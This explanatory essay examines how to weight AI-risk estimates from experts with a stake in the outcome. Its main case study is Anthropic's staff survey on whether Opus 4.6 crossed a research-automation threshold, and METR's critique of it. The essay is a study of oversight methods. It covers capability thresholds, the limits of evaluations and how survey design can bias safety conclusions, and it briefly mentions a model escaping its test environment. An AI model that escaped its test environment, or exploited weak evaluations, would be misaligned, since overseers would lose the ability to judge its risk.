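# Weighting risk estimates from experts with a stake in the outcome, such as employees of AI developers

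## What is an interested expert, and why ask one?

An interested expert is someone who has relevant knowledge of a question and whose finances, career, reputation or cause will be helped or hurt by what other people conclude about it. Examples include an engineer estimating the cost of a project her own firm is bidding for, and an employee of an AI developer when a regulator asks how likely the company's next model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Risk assessors in nuclear power, environmental health and medicine have long asked experts for probabilities when data were scarce, and some of those experts had a stake in the answer. The problem is harder than usual with AI because many of the people who work most closely with the systems are employed by the companies that sell them, and there is very little to check their estimates against.

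### Why the numbers rest on judgement

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, contrasts this with AI catastrophes, which have not happened and whose near misses have not been well documented. So no one can validate a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that data are scarce even for harm that AI has already done. It allows a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk.

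Developers and outside institutes test AI models, often heavily, but a test measures what a model can do under controlled conditions. Suppose a model solves most of a set of hacking exercises. Its score doesn't measure how many criminal groups will use the model, how often they will attack, how well their targets defend themselves or how much a successful attack costs. Murray and colleagues ask people to estimate each of these quantities separately, given the test score, and then combine the estimates into an expected yearly loss. A typical question is how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI model could develop a particular type of malware, if a particular coding task is the hardest the model can solve.

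Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of expert judgement as partly a way to make up for weak evaluations, and they warn that relying on it too much shifts the burden of uncertainty onto opinion. They seem right, but this reliance is hard to avoid for now.

### How an elicitation runs

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts where data are scarce. Versions differ, but a typical one goes like this:

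1. The analyst defines the question: which event, how much harm, by what date, on what assumptions about policy.
2. The analyst briefs the experts, giving them the background data, some practice with probabilities and a warning about common biases. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) asks for this training because health professionals seldom have much background in statistics.
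3. Each expert gives a private estimate with written reasons. Murray and colleagues ask for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies inside the range.
4. The experts discuss their differences.
5. Each expert estimates again and is free to change nothing.
6. The analyst combines the second estimates by a pooling formula, which may be as simple as an average.

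*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) describes an older protocol, from a risk analysis of nuclear power plants, in which experts do more work between meetings. The experts first exchange views, then carry out separate studies. When they meet again, they compare their approaches but not their probabilities, and the analyst then questions each of them individually. The group sees and debates everyone's probabilities only after that. The experts don't have to agree, and the analyst averages their final estimates. This keeps the full breadth of opinion, but the group as a whole may not endorse the result.

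An expert's written reasons matter a good deal when the expert has a stake in the outcome. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) recommends them because they make hidden biases easier to notice and outlying answers easier to interpret. An assessor can do little with a bare "1%" from a company employee. If the employee adds that a particular safeguard stopped every attack in internal trials, the assessor can ask to see the results.

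Asking experts to estimate a risk can be useless if the outcome is loosely defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, in which 272 experts answered anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's answers in between. For "dangerous capabilities", their mean probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%, if organisations and governments took no additional measures. Forecasting tournaments had produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference may come from how "catastrophe" was defined. The Delphi study counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions and rights, while one of the tournaments required about 800 million deaths.

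### Calibration, odds and log-odds

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty different events a 10% chance. If about five of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If fifteen happen, she has underestimated the risk, because 30% of the events occurred. Nobody can make this count for AI catastrophes, and Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. An assessor therefore has to test an expert's calibration on other questions.

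Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 0.25 = −1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

Log-odds are useful because percentages compress differences at the low end of the scale, where most estimates of catastrophe lie. Going from 1% to 2% looks trivial next to going from 10% to 20%, although both steps double the risk. In log-odds, the steps are nearly the same size, at 0.70 and 0.81. The scale also makes bias simple to express. If an expert's interest leads her to report half the odds she should, her log-odds fall by 0.69 whatever her starting estimate, so 20% becomes about 11% and 2% becomes about 1%. An assessor who knew the size of the distortion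 could add it back.

### Bias from thinking and bias from wanting

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide the errors in expert estimates into two types. A cognitive bias is a systematic difference between a person's answer and the answer a formal rule gives. For instance, people sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, though most accept the correction once someone shows them the logic. Overconfidence, which makes people state ranges that are too narrow, is much harder to correct. A motivational bias arises when the desirability of an event, consequence or choice influences the judgement, as when a contractor underestimates costs to win a bid. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt rate some cognitive biases as easy to correct, but they rate all motivational biases as hard to correct.

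Motivational bias can raise a risk estimate as well as lower it. A 2015 list of such biases includes wishful thinking, but also the wish to be prudent, which raises estimates of harm. Some environmental risk assessments lean that way on purpose. A campaigner who warns about AI can therefore be as biased as an employee who plays the danger down. The bias closest to the employee's case is the "desirability of options", where an expert bends the probabilities towards a preferred decision, such as releasing a model. The list's evidence for this bias was only anecdotal, so an assessor can't use it to judge how large the effect is.

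Motivational bias can also be unintentional. Two employees might both report a 1% risk. One privately believes 5% but lowers the answer to protect the company. The other believes 1%, but would have believed 5% if years of salary and friendships had not led her to read reassuring evidence more generously than alarming evidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt give the everyday example of people underestimating how long software projects will take, even when nobody pressures them to and they gain nothing by it.

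Both employees give the assessor the same number, but they need different treatment. Confidentiality, or a reward for accuracy, might get the employee who misreports to give their real estimate of 5%. The employee whose belief has moved would take the same reward and honestly repeat 1%. Hypothetical bets have a similar limit. An analyst can ask an expert who has given a middle value for some quantity whether she would rather bet that the truth lies above or below it. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most experts find they prefer one side and are then willing to move their estimate. This works when the number an expert reports differs from the one she would act on, but it helps much less when her willingness to bet has shifted along with her belief.

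### Why not leave them out?

*Expert opinion in decision-making* (2026), a review of how researchers consult experts, notes that many organisations require experts to declare conflicts of interest and may limit participation where the conflicts are substantial. Asking only people without a stake would avoid these conflicts, but for AI it would also exclude scarce knowledge. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report thought that meaningful estimates need people who know both AI development and a risk domain such as cyberattack, and they found such people very rare. Some of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the companies, whose staff work with models before release and hear about internal incidents that never become public.

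A recent survey shows how outsiders infer a model's capabilities from its developer's behaviour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and forecasters estimated when a major government would first restrict the release of an AI system. Those who expected it early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. That inference is reasonable, but an employee who had tested the model would not have needed to make it.

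Relying on the employee also has a drawback, since her estimate can reflect her interests as well as her knowledge. The workshop participants also worried that developers publicise successes and not failures, which would skew the evidence before any expert made an estimate. The 2026 review counts professional, institutional and intellectual interests as stakes, along with financial ones, and few people who know enough about AI to be worth asking have none of these.

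Saeri and colleagues include interested experts in their panel. They acknowledge that some panellists may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that pooling anonymous answers limits how much any one person's interest can affect the result. This is true of a single eccentric answer among many. But if a large part of the panel is biased in the same direction, the average will be too, and anonymity makes it harder for readers to adjust for that bias.

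### The spread of estimates, and a panel of four

Published estimates vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in spring 2023 on the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Over the project, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among "sceptical" participants and fell from 25% to 20% among "concerned" participants. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points and by a twelfth in log-odds (from 5.81 to 5.34). Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so plain misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement.

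The organisers picked the two groups because they disagreed and did not sort anyone by employer, so this was not a split between insiders and outsiders. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the domain experts who made up the concerned group. Evidently, two groups' estimates can differ by a factor of 250 even when the groups are not divided by whether their members work for an AI developer.

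Risk estimates also depend on assumptions about how fast AI will advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI advances slowly and at 1% if it advances rapidly. For such a catastrophe by 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%.

A hypothetical panel makes it easier to compare ways of handling such disagreement. An assessor asks four experts, two of whom work for an AI developer, for the probability of one defined AI catastrophe within five years.

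| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| Employee B | 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| Outsider C | 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| Outsider D | 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |

C's odds are eleven times A's, and D's are about twelve times B's. Several explanations fit the table equally well. The employees may be biased, or they may have seen test results that would also reassure C and D. The outsiders may have built their careers on warnings, or joined the panel because they were already worried; Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk are more concerned than experts in general. Or people who believe in a 20% risk may avoid jobs at AI developers, in which case A and B would give low numbers even if their jobs had not changed their minds.

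Waiting would not help much either. A gave a 99% probability to five years passing without the catastrophe, and D gave 80%. If the five years do pass without it, an assessor who began by trusting them equally would move only to about 55 to 45 in A's favour.

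## What happened when Anthropic's staff judged a safety threshold?

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its newest Claude model, Opus 4.6, could replace a junior researcher. Its automated tests could no longer settle the question, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Like A and B on the hypothetical panel, they worked for the company selling the model. Anthropic published a summary of their answers and let an outside reviewer see the questions, so readers can fairly easily trace how those opinions led to a safety conclusion.

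### Why the tests ran out

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds and promises extra safeguards for models that cross them. A model crosses the threshold at issue here, AI R&D-4, if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The worry is that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk stop working.

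Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the technical document that accompanied the model, describes the tests. In one, the model had to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup and 190-fold with the standard one. Another set of tasks included scaled-down versions of the company's own research projects. Anthropic would have felt confident in ruling the threshold out if the model had scored below 0.60 on these, but it scored 0.61. Opus 4.6 still failed a few tasks. For example, the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed only 66% of the harder checks, against a target of 90%.

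A low score on these tests would have been reassuring, since a model that can't do short research exercises can't do a researcher's job. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can do the job, because the exercises are short and have clear goals, while a researcher has to manage weeks of vaguely defined work. Anthropic also looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6 in practice, and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed and an entry-level human would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than the exercises, but Anthropic did not say how many there were, and it based its decision primarily on the staff survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also used the survey and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

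### Sixteen answers and five follow-ups

The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven of the 16 employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. In this first count, nearly a third of the respondents put Opus 4.6 over the threshold or within three months of it.

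Anthropic then contacted only those five. It had a reason to, because several of them had given inconsistent answers, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Every change it reported was towards "no". Anthropic gave the final tally as 0 out of 16 in the system card, and also wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

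Checking odd answers is sensible, but Anthropic checked only the alarming ones. One of the eleven might also have misread the question, or ticked "unlikely" while reporting an enormous gain in productivity. One-sided checking probably can't explain the zero by itself, since a person who believed in replacement would usually have said so the first time and stuck to it. The conversations themselves matter more, because an employee who gets a message asking whether she really meant the alarming answer can easily guess which answer would cause less trouble.

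The same employees estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. A gain of 100% means getting twice as much done, and 700% means eight times as much. If all 16 gave an estimate and only one said 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%. Such a wide range for the same model suggests that they had very different jobs or very different ideas of what "productive" meant.

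The choice of respondents also affected the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Opus 4.5, reported a survey of 18 staff who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None of them thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. In February, Anthropic added people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, and got lower productivity estimates than it had from heavy users. It reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. Both points are fair, but the change makes the two surveys hard to compare.

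### METR's objections

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a review of this part of the Risk Report in May 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this (METR, 2026). METR relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly on the lack of public reports, after months of use, that the model had automated any important field of research. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report.

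The most damaging objection concerns the answers employees could choose from. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest option was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. An employee who believed the chance was 1% would have had to give the same answer as one who believed it was 45%. The four members of the hypothetical panel, whose estimates run from 1% to 20%, would all have chosen "unlikely" too. Sixteen such answers can't show that a probability is very low, even if every one was honest and well judged. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

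METR also doubted that the employees were calibrated on questions about how AI affects their work. It especially doubted their guesses about how capable a model could become with better tools when people had not used the model for long. It rated this objection and the one about answer options "significant", meaning that they add real uncertainty but don't overturn the conclusion.

METR rated the survey's framing as a minor issue. The survey's title named the safety level, and its opening told employees that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question, presented in a table, was about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could plausibly lead people to understate what the model could do. It also rated the small sample and the selective follow-up as minor issues. This ranking seems right, because 160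 employees ticking the same coarse box would not have been much more informative than 16.

Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic used the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. A model could also speed up AI research dramatically without fully replacing anyone, for example by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. An employee of a company where this was happening could still correctly answer "no" to the survey question.

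METR also found a mistake in the count. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", though it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct count is 15 people who put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one who gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, a word the Risk Report left out.

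These expected corrections are the closest thing to a reply in METR's account, which records no rebuttal on the answer options or on calibration. Anthropic had already conceded in the system card that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". METR's review was also limited, because it saw only summaries of the five conversations, though it found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. Its agreement with Anthropic also let the company veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing.

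### What zero out of 16 can show

If Anthropic had drawn its 16 respondents at random from a large technical staff, and a share p of that staff would say "yes", the chance of all 16 saying "no" would be (1 − p)¹⁶. If p were 30%, this chance would be only about 0.3%, so a unanimous "no" would be strong evidence against a share that high. Researchers conventionally rule out values of p that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. A unanimous "no" from 16 people is therefore compatible with one employee in six believing "yes".

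The bound changes a good deal with the treatment of the five people whom Anthropic contacted:

| Way of counting | "Yes" answers | Upper bound on the share of staff (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final count | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the person who gave no direct answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting that person as a "yes" | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| First answers, before the follow-up | 5 of 16 | 55% |

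Anthropic would need 59 randomly chosen respondents, none answering "yes", to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Even these figures are too generous, because nothing suggests that the sample was random. Anthropic chose the mix of roles, and it did not describe how it picked people within each role or how many declined. Colleagues also talk to one another, so 16 answers may contain fewer than 16 independent judgements. If a few influential people had decided that Opus 4.6 was overrated, several answers might reflect that one opinion.

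A larger random sample would fix some of this, but it would still measure only how many employees hold a belief. If everyone at the company shared a blind spot, a survey of all staff could return a unanimous but wrong "no" without any sampling error.

It is also unclear how many "yes" answers should count as a warning. Anthropic said it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most or all parts of the company, but it set no number in advance. A company that picks the number after seeing the answers can pick one that suits it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has objected to a majority rule. One argument against such a rule is that only a few people may know about a new capability. If a model could already replace junior researchers in one team out of five, most employees could truthfully say that it couldn't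 replace anyone near them. But a rule that treated a single "yes" as a warning would often give false alarms if, as Anthropic reported, up to five people in 16 can misunderstand the question or change their minds about it.

### Can people judge how much AI helps them?

METR's doubts about calibration come largely from its own experiment. In a randomised trial in 2025, it followed 16 experienced open-source developers through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. But tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when the true figure was about 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of roughly one and a half.

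The slowdown is now out of date, since the developers were using the tools of early 2025. METR's later data suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and left out tasks where they expected AI to help most. The more lasting finding is that skilled people could be wrong, even after finishing a task, about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

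If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overrated the model, and their "no" to full replacement would be more likely to be right than it seems. But people in the trial were judging work they had just done, while Anthropic's staff were forecasting what a model could do after three months of tooling improvements. A developer might overrate the help she gets today and still underrate what the same model could do with better tooling.

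METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they use AI tools at work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much the tools helped them. They would have known about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more careful. They also do different work from engineers at an AI developer, so AI may actually have helped them less. Because the survey relied on self-reports, we can't tell which explanation is right, and METR's answers aren't necessarily correct just because they are the lowest.

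### The "4x" figure and what came next

Anthropic kept using staff surveys for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported that employees had become about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant or how seriously Anthropic took it, because the company had published almost nothing about the survey. It sets out several things that "four times" could mean:

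- The company would be equally well off if it gave up AI and everyone worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding.
- The company would be equally well off if it gave up AI and hired enough similar people to be four times as large.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last of these can be true while the first is far from true. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of eight. She worked eight times as fast, but she wouldn't have bothered to make the chart without AI, so the company gained much less than seven hours of useful work.

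The survey implies either a radical or a modest acceleration of AI progress, depending on which meaning is used. Redwood Research uses a simple model in which the speed of research is proportional to the speed of staff raised to the power 0.55, if computing power for experiments stays the same. The model also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. If staff work four times as fast at everything, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that staff work about 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.18 times as fast.

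Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was a doubling of overall progress, which it said would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. In Redwood's model, a 5.3-fold speed-up is enough. The exponents in that model are guesses, and Redwood thinks values from 0.3 to 0.7 are somewhat plausible. Even so, the gap between 5.3 and 40 needs explaining, and part of the reason may be that "productivity" means different things in Anthropic's survey and Redwood's formula.

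Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about these definitions than from an unbiased sample of staff. METR wanted more respondents and more neutral wording. These aims conflict somewhat, because careful forecasters are rare and may already be known inside the company for their views. Redwood's preference seems better for the question about Mythos Preview. A precise average from hundreds of people isn't much use if they all understood the question slightly differently.

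In its next Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic considered other evidence alongside its staff's opinions, including a test of how well models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Webull (2026), an investment platform, reports that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The same difficulty had led it to ask 16 employees for their opinions six months earlier. Webull also reports that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". In February the rating had been "very low".

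Anthropic has also used its own models as judges. It has published an index of how far its research is automated, using ratings from its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and message channels and had it review a draft of the August report. The review opened with a note that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, and later described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticism. A model has no salary or shares to protect, and it can rate far more work than a staff panel can. But Anthropic trained it and wrote its instructions, so its ratings are no more independent of the company than an employee's, and an assessor would want them checked against ratings by people outside the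 company.

### Ordinary misjudgement or the effect of a stake?

The evidence doesn't show that the 16 employees told their employer what it wanted to hear. Their final answer was probably right, since METR reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 by other means. The developers in METR's trial were not deciding whether a company could release a model, yet they misjudged their own speed by a factor of 1.5, so errors of that size can evidently occur without a conflict of interest.

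A "yes" would also have added little to Anthropic's obligations. A model that crosses AI R&D-4 needs a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid depending on difficult judgements about this threshold. Employees may still have cared about the company's reputation or the value of their shares, but they had less reason to favour a "no" than if they had been voting on whether to cancel a launch.

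A stake in the outcome could have affected the result even if it didn't affect any of the 16 respondents. Other people at Anthropic chose the coarse answer options, wrote the heading about capabilities they didn't expect to see, and decided to contact only the five employees who gave alarming answers. All three choices made a reassuring result more likely. People who hoped to release the model might make such choices without noticing, but so might people with no stake who were in a hurry.

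The survey did not include a comparison that could separate these explanations. Anthropic could have asked the same question of outside researchers who had used the model just as much but had nothing to gain from its release, letting them answer with any percentage. It could also have told only a random half of its staff what the survey was for. A gap between the outsiders and the staff, or between the two halves of the staff, would have given an assessor some idea of how far, in log-odds, the employees' interest had shifted their estimates.

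## Which way do the interests of AI developers' employees push?

An assessor who wants to correct for an employee's interest first has to know which way it pushes, because a correction in the wrong direction is worse than none. Suppose that employee B on the hypothetical panel, who said 2%, works on a safety team. Without that interest she would have said 1%, but she doubled her odds because alarming numbers help her team hire. An assessor who assumes that company staff always play risks down might double her odds again and arrive at almost 4%, which is about four times too high instead of twice.

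### Interests that lower an estimate

Many employees of AI developers own shares or options in the company, which lose value if regulators or executives decide that a product is too dangerous to sell. This gives those employees a financial interest in low estimates of the product's risk. Release schedules also discourage high estimates, since one made in the last weeks before a launch could hold up hundreds of colleagues. Loyalty has the same effect, though it involves less calculation, because a high estimate implies criticism of work that the employee's friends did.

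Fear of regulation and liability mostly affects what people write down. If a model later causes harm, a claimant's lawyers could cite an internal memo estimating a 5% chance of that harm as evidence that the company knew of the risk. An employee who understands this may believe the chance is 5% and tell colleagues so, but leave the figure out of a written report.

### Interests that raise an estimate

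An employee who says the next model could take down a power grid is also telling investors and customers how capable it is. An established company can gain from strict rules if it can afford compliance staff that start-ups can't. Safety teams also have a stake, because their budget and influence over releases depend on colleagues believing the danger is serious.

The same interest can favor a high risk estimate on one question and a low one on another. A safety team gains from a high estimate of the danger a model would pose without safeguards but, if it also designed the safeguards, from a low estimate of the danger that remains. Similarly, shareholders do best when people expect AI to be enormously capable and their own company's AI to be safe.

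### Who joins and who stays

Company staff could differ from outsiders in their views on risk even if interests affected no one's judgement. People who think powerful AI is coming have more reason to take a job building it, and that belief is associated with both enthusiasm and fear. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had written AI papers, conducted in the summer of 2024. In it, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1% of those who disagreed).

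Departures then change the mix of opinions among employees. Imagine a company with 100 employees, of whom 60 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 40 put it at 1%. Each year 30% of the worried group leave, but only 10% of the others. After three years, about 21 worried employees and 29 unworried ones remain. The median estimate has fallen from 20% to 1%, and the mean from about 12% to 9%, though nobody has changed their mind or misstated their estimate.

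Some employees who worry about AI risk stay at AI developers, and others leave. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would otherwise leave. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Worry can therefore keep people on a safety team but drive them out of other jobs, so a company's safety staff may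 end up more worried than their colleagues.

### Is talk of catastrophe marketing?

The heads of AI companies have themselves made alarming statements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman of OpenAI has said superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

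A sceptic can make a good case that such warnings are advertising. A product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, and investors are paying for power. The speaker risks little by giving the warning, because it has no deadline and no one can check it. It makes the speaker look like the responsible developer whom governments should consult. It may also draw attention away from complaints that would cost developers money now, such as those about training on copyrighted text. O'Donovan and colleagues worry that a few technology leaders dominate the debate in this way, and they found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest concern.

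That 3% shows that the leaders' emphasis is unusual, but not that they are insincere. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, points out that someone can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still rank other things above it.

Defenders of the companies reply that firms rarely gain by calling their products dangerous. A warning gives regulators a reason to act, claimants something to quote and cautious customers a reason to wait. A company that only wanted to advertise its power could talk about curing diseases instead. The marketing argument also does not easily explain why some academics with no AI model to sell give similar probabilities.

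The argument is strongest for vague, distant warnings about AI in general, and weak for an admission that a company's current model has escaped its test environment. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low", while the company's chief executive had publicly put the risk from AI as a whole at 10–25%. Both estimates can be sincere, because they cover different risks. But each also suits the company, so the high estimate is poor evidence that Anthropic was candid about the low one.

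### What surveys show by employer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. One of its questions asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives these medians:

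| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

People in industry expected slightly more good and no less harm. This is some evidence against a large downward bias, but it's weaker than it looks, because "industry" includes anyone who does machine learning for a bank or a carmaker. People also tend to give round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% even if their estimates above and below it differ a good deal.

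AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. It also reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets the names of researchers to survey. Those are the researchers whose bias an assessor most wants to measure.

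*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, lists key technical staff at frontier AI companies among its experts, alongside leading academics, economists and policy specialists. But the institute's 2026 results combine all these experts into one group. In those results, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Company staff's estimates could have been well below or above 62%. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also reports its experts' answers only in aggregate.

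O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers by sector, though they asked for opinions rather than probabilities. Researchers in firms were more likely to think the public was too worried about AI's risks. That fits the idea that a stake makes people play risks down, but it fits equally well with less worried people being more likely to join firms. However, researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and raising concerns about hype is unlikely to help a firm sell AI.

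None of these surveys gives a separate risk estimate for employees of the leading AI developers. The available individual statements don't suggest that everyone inside says 1% or 2%, like A and B on the hypothetical panel. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the risk to a coin toss in the Palisade interviews. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and according to SMARTmania, it acknowledges that the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say and that safety teams were over-represented. These statements show that high estimates exist inside the companies, but not how common they are.

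### What employees may say, and what it costs them

Confidentiality agreements can keep an employee from describing an incident or an unreleased model even when she is free to give a risk estimate. An assessor then gets her estimate without the reasons needed to check it. Restrictions on criticism do more damage because they suppress bad news but not good news.

In the best-known example, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the commitment not to criticise it. An assessor who had previously taken former employees' silence as reassurance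 would have been misled.

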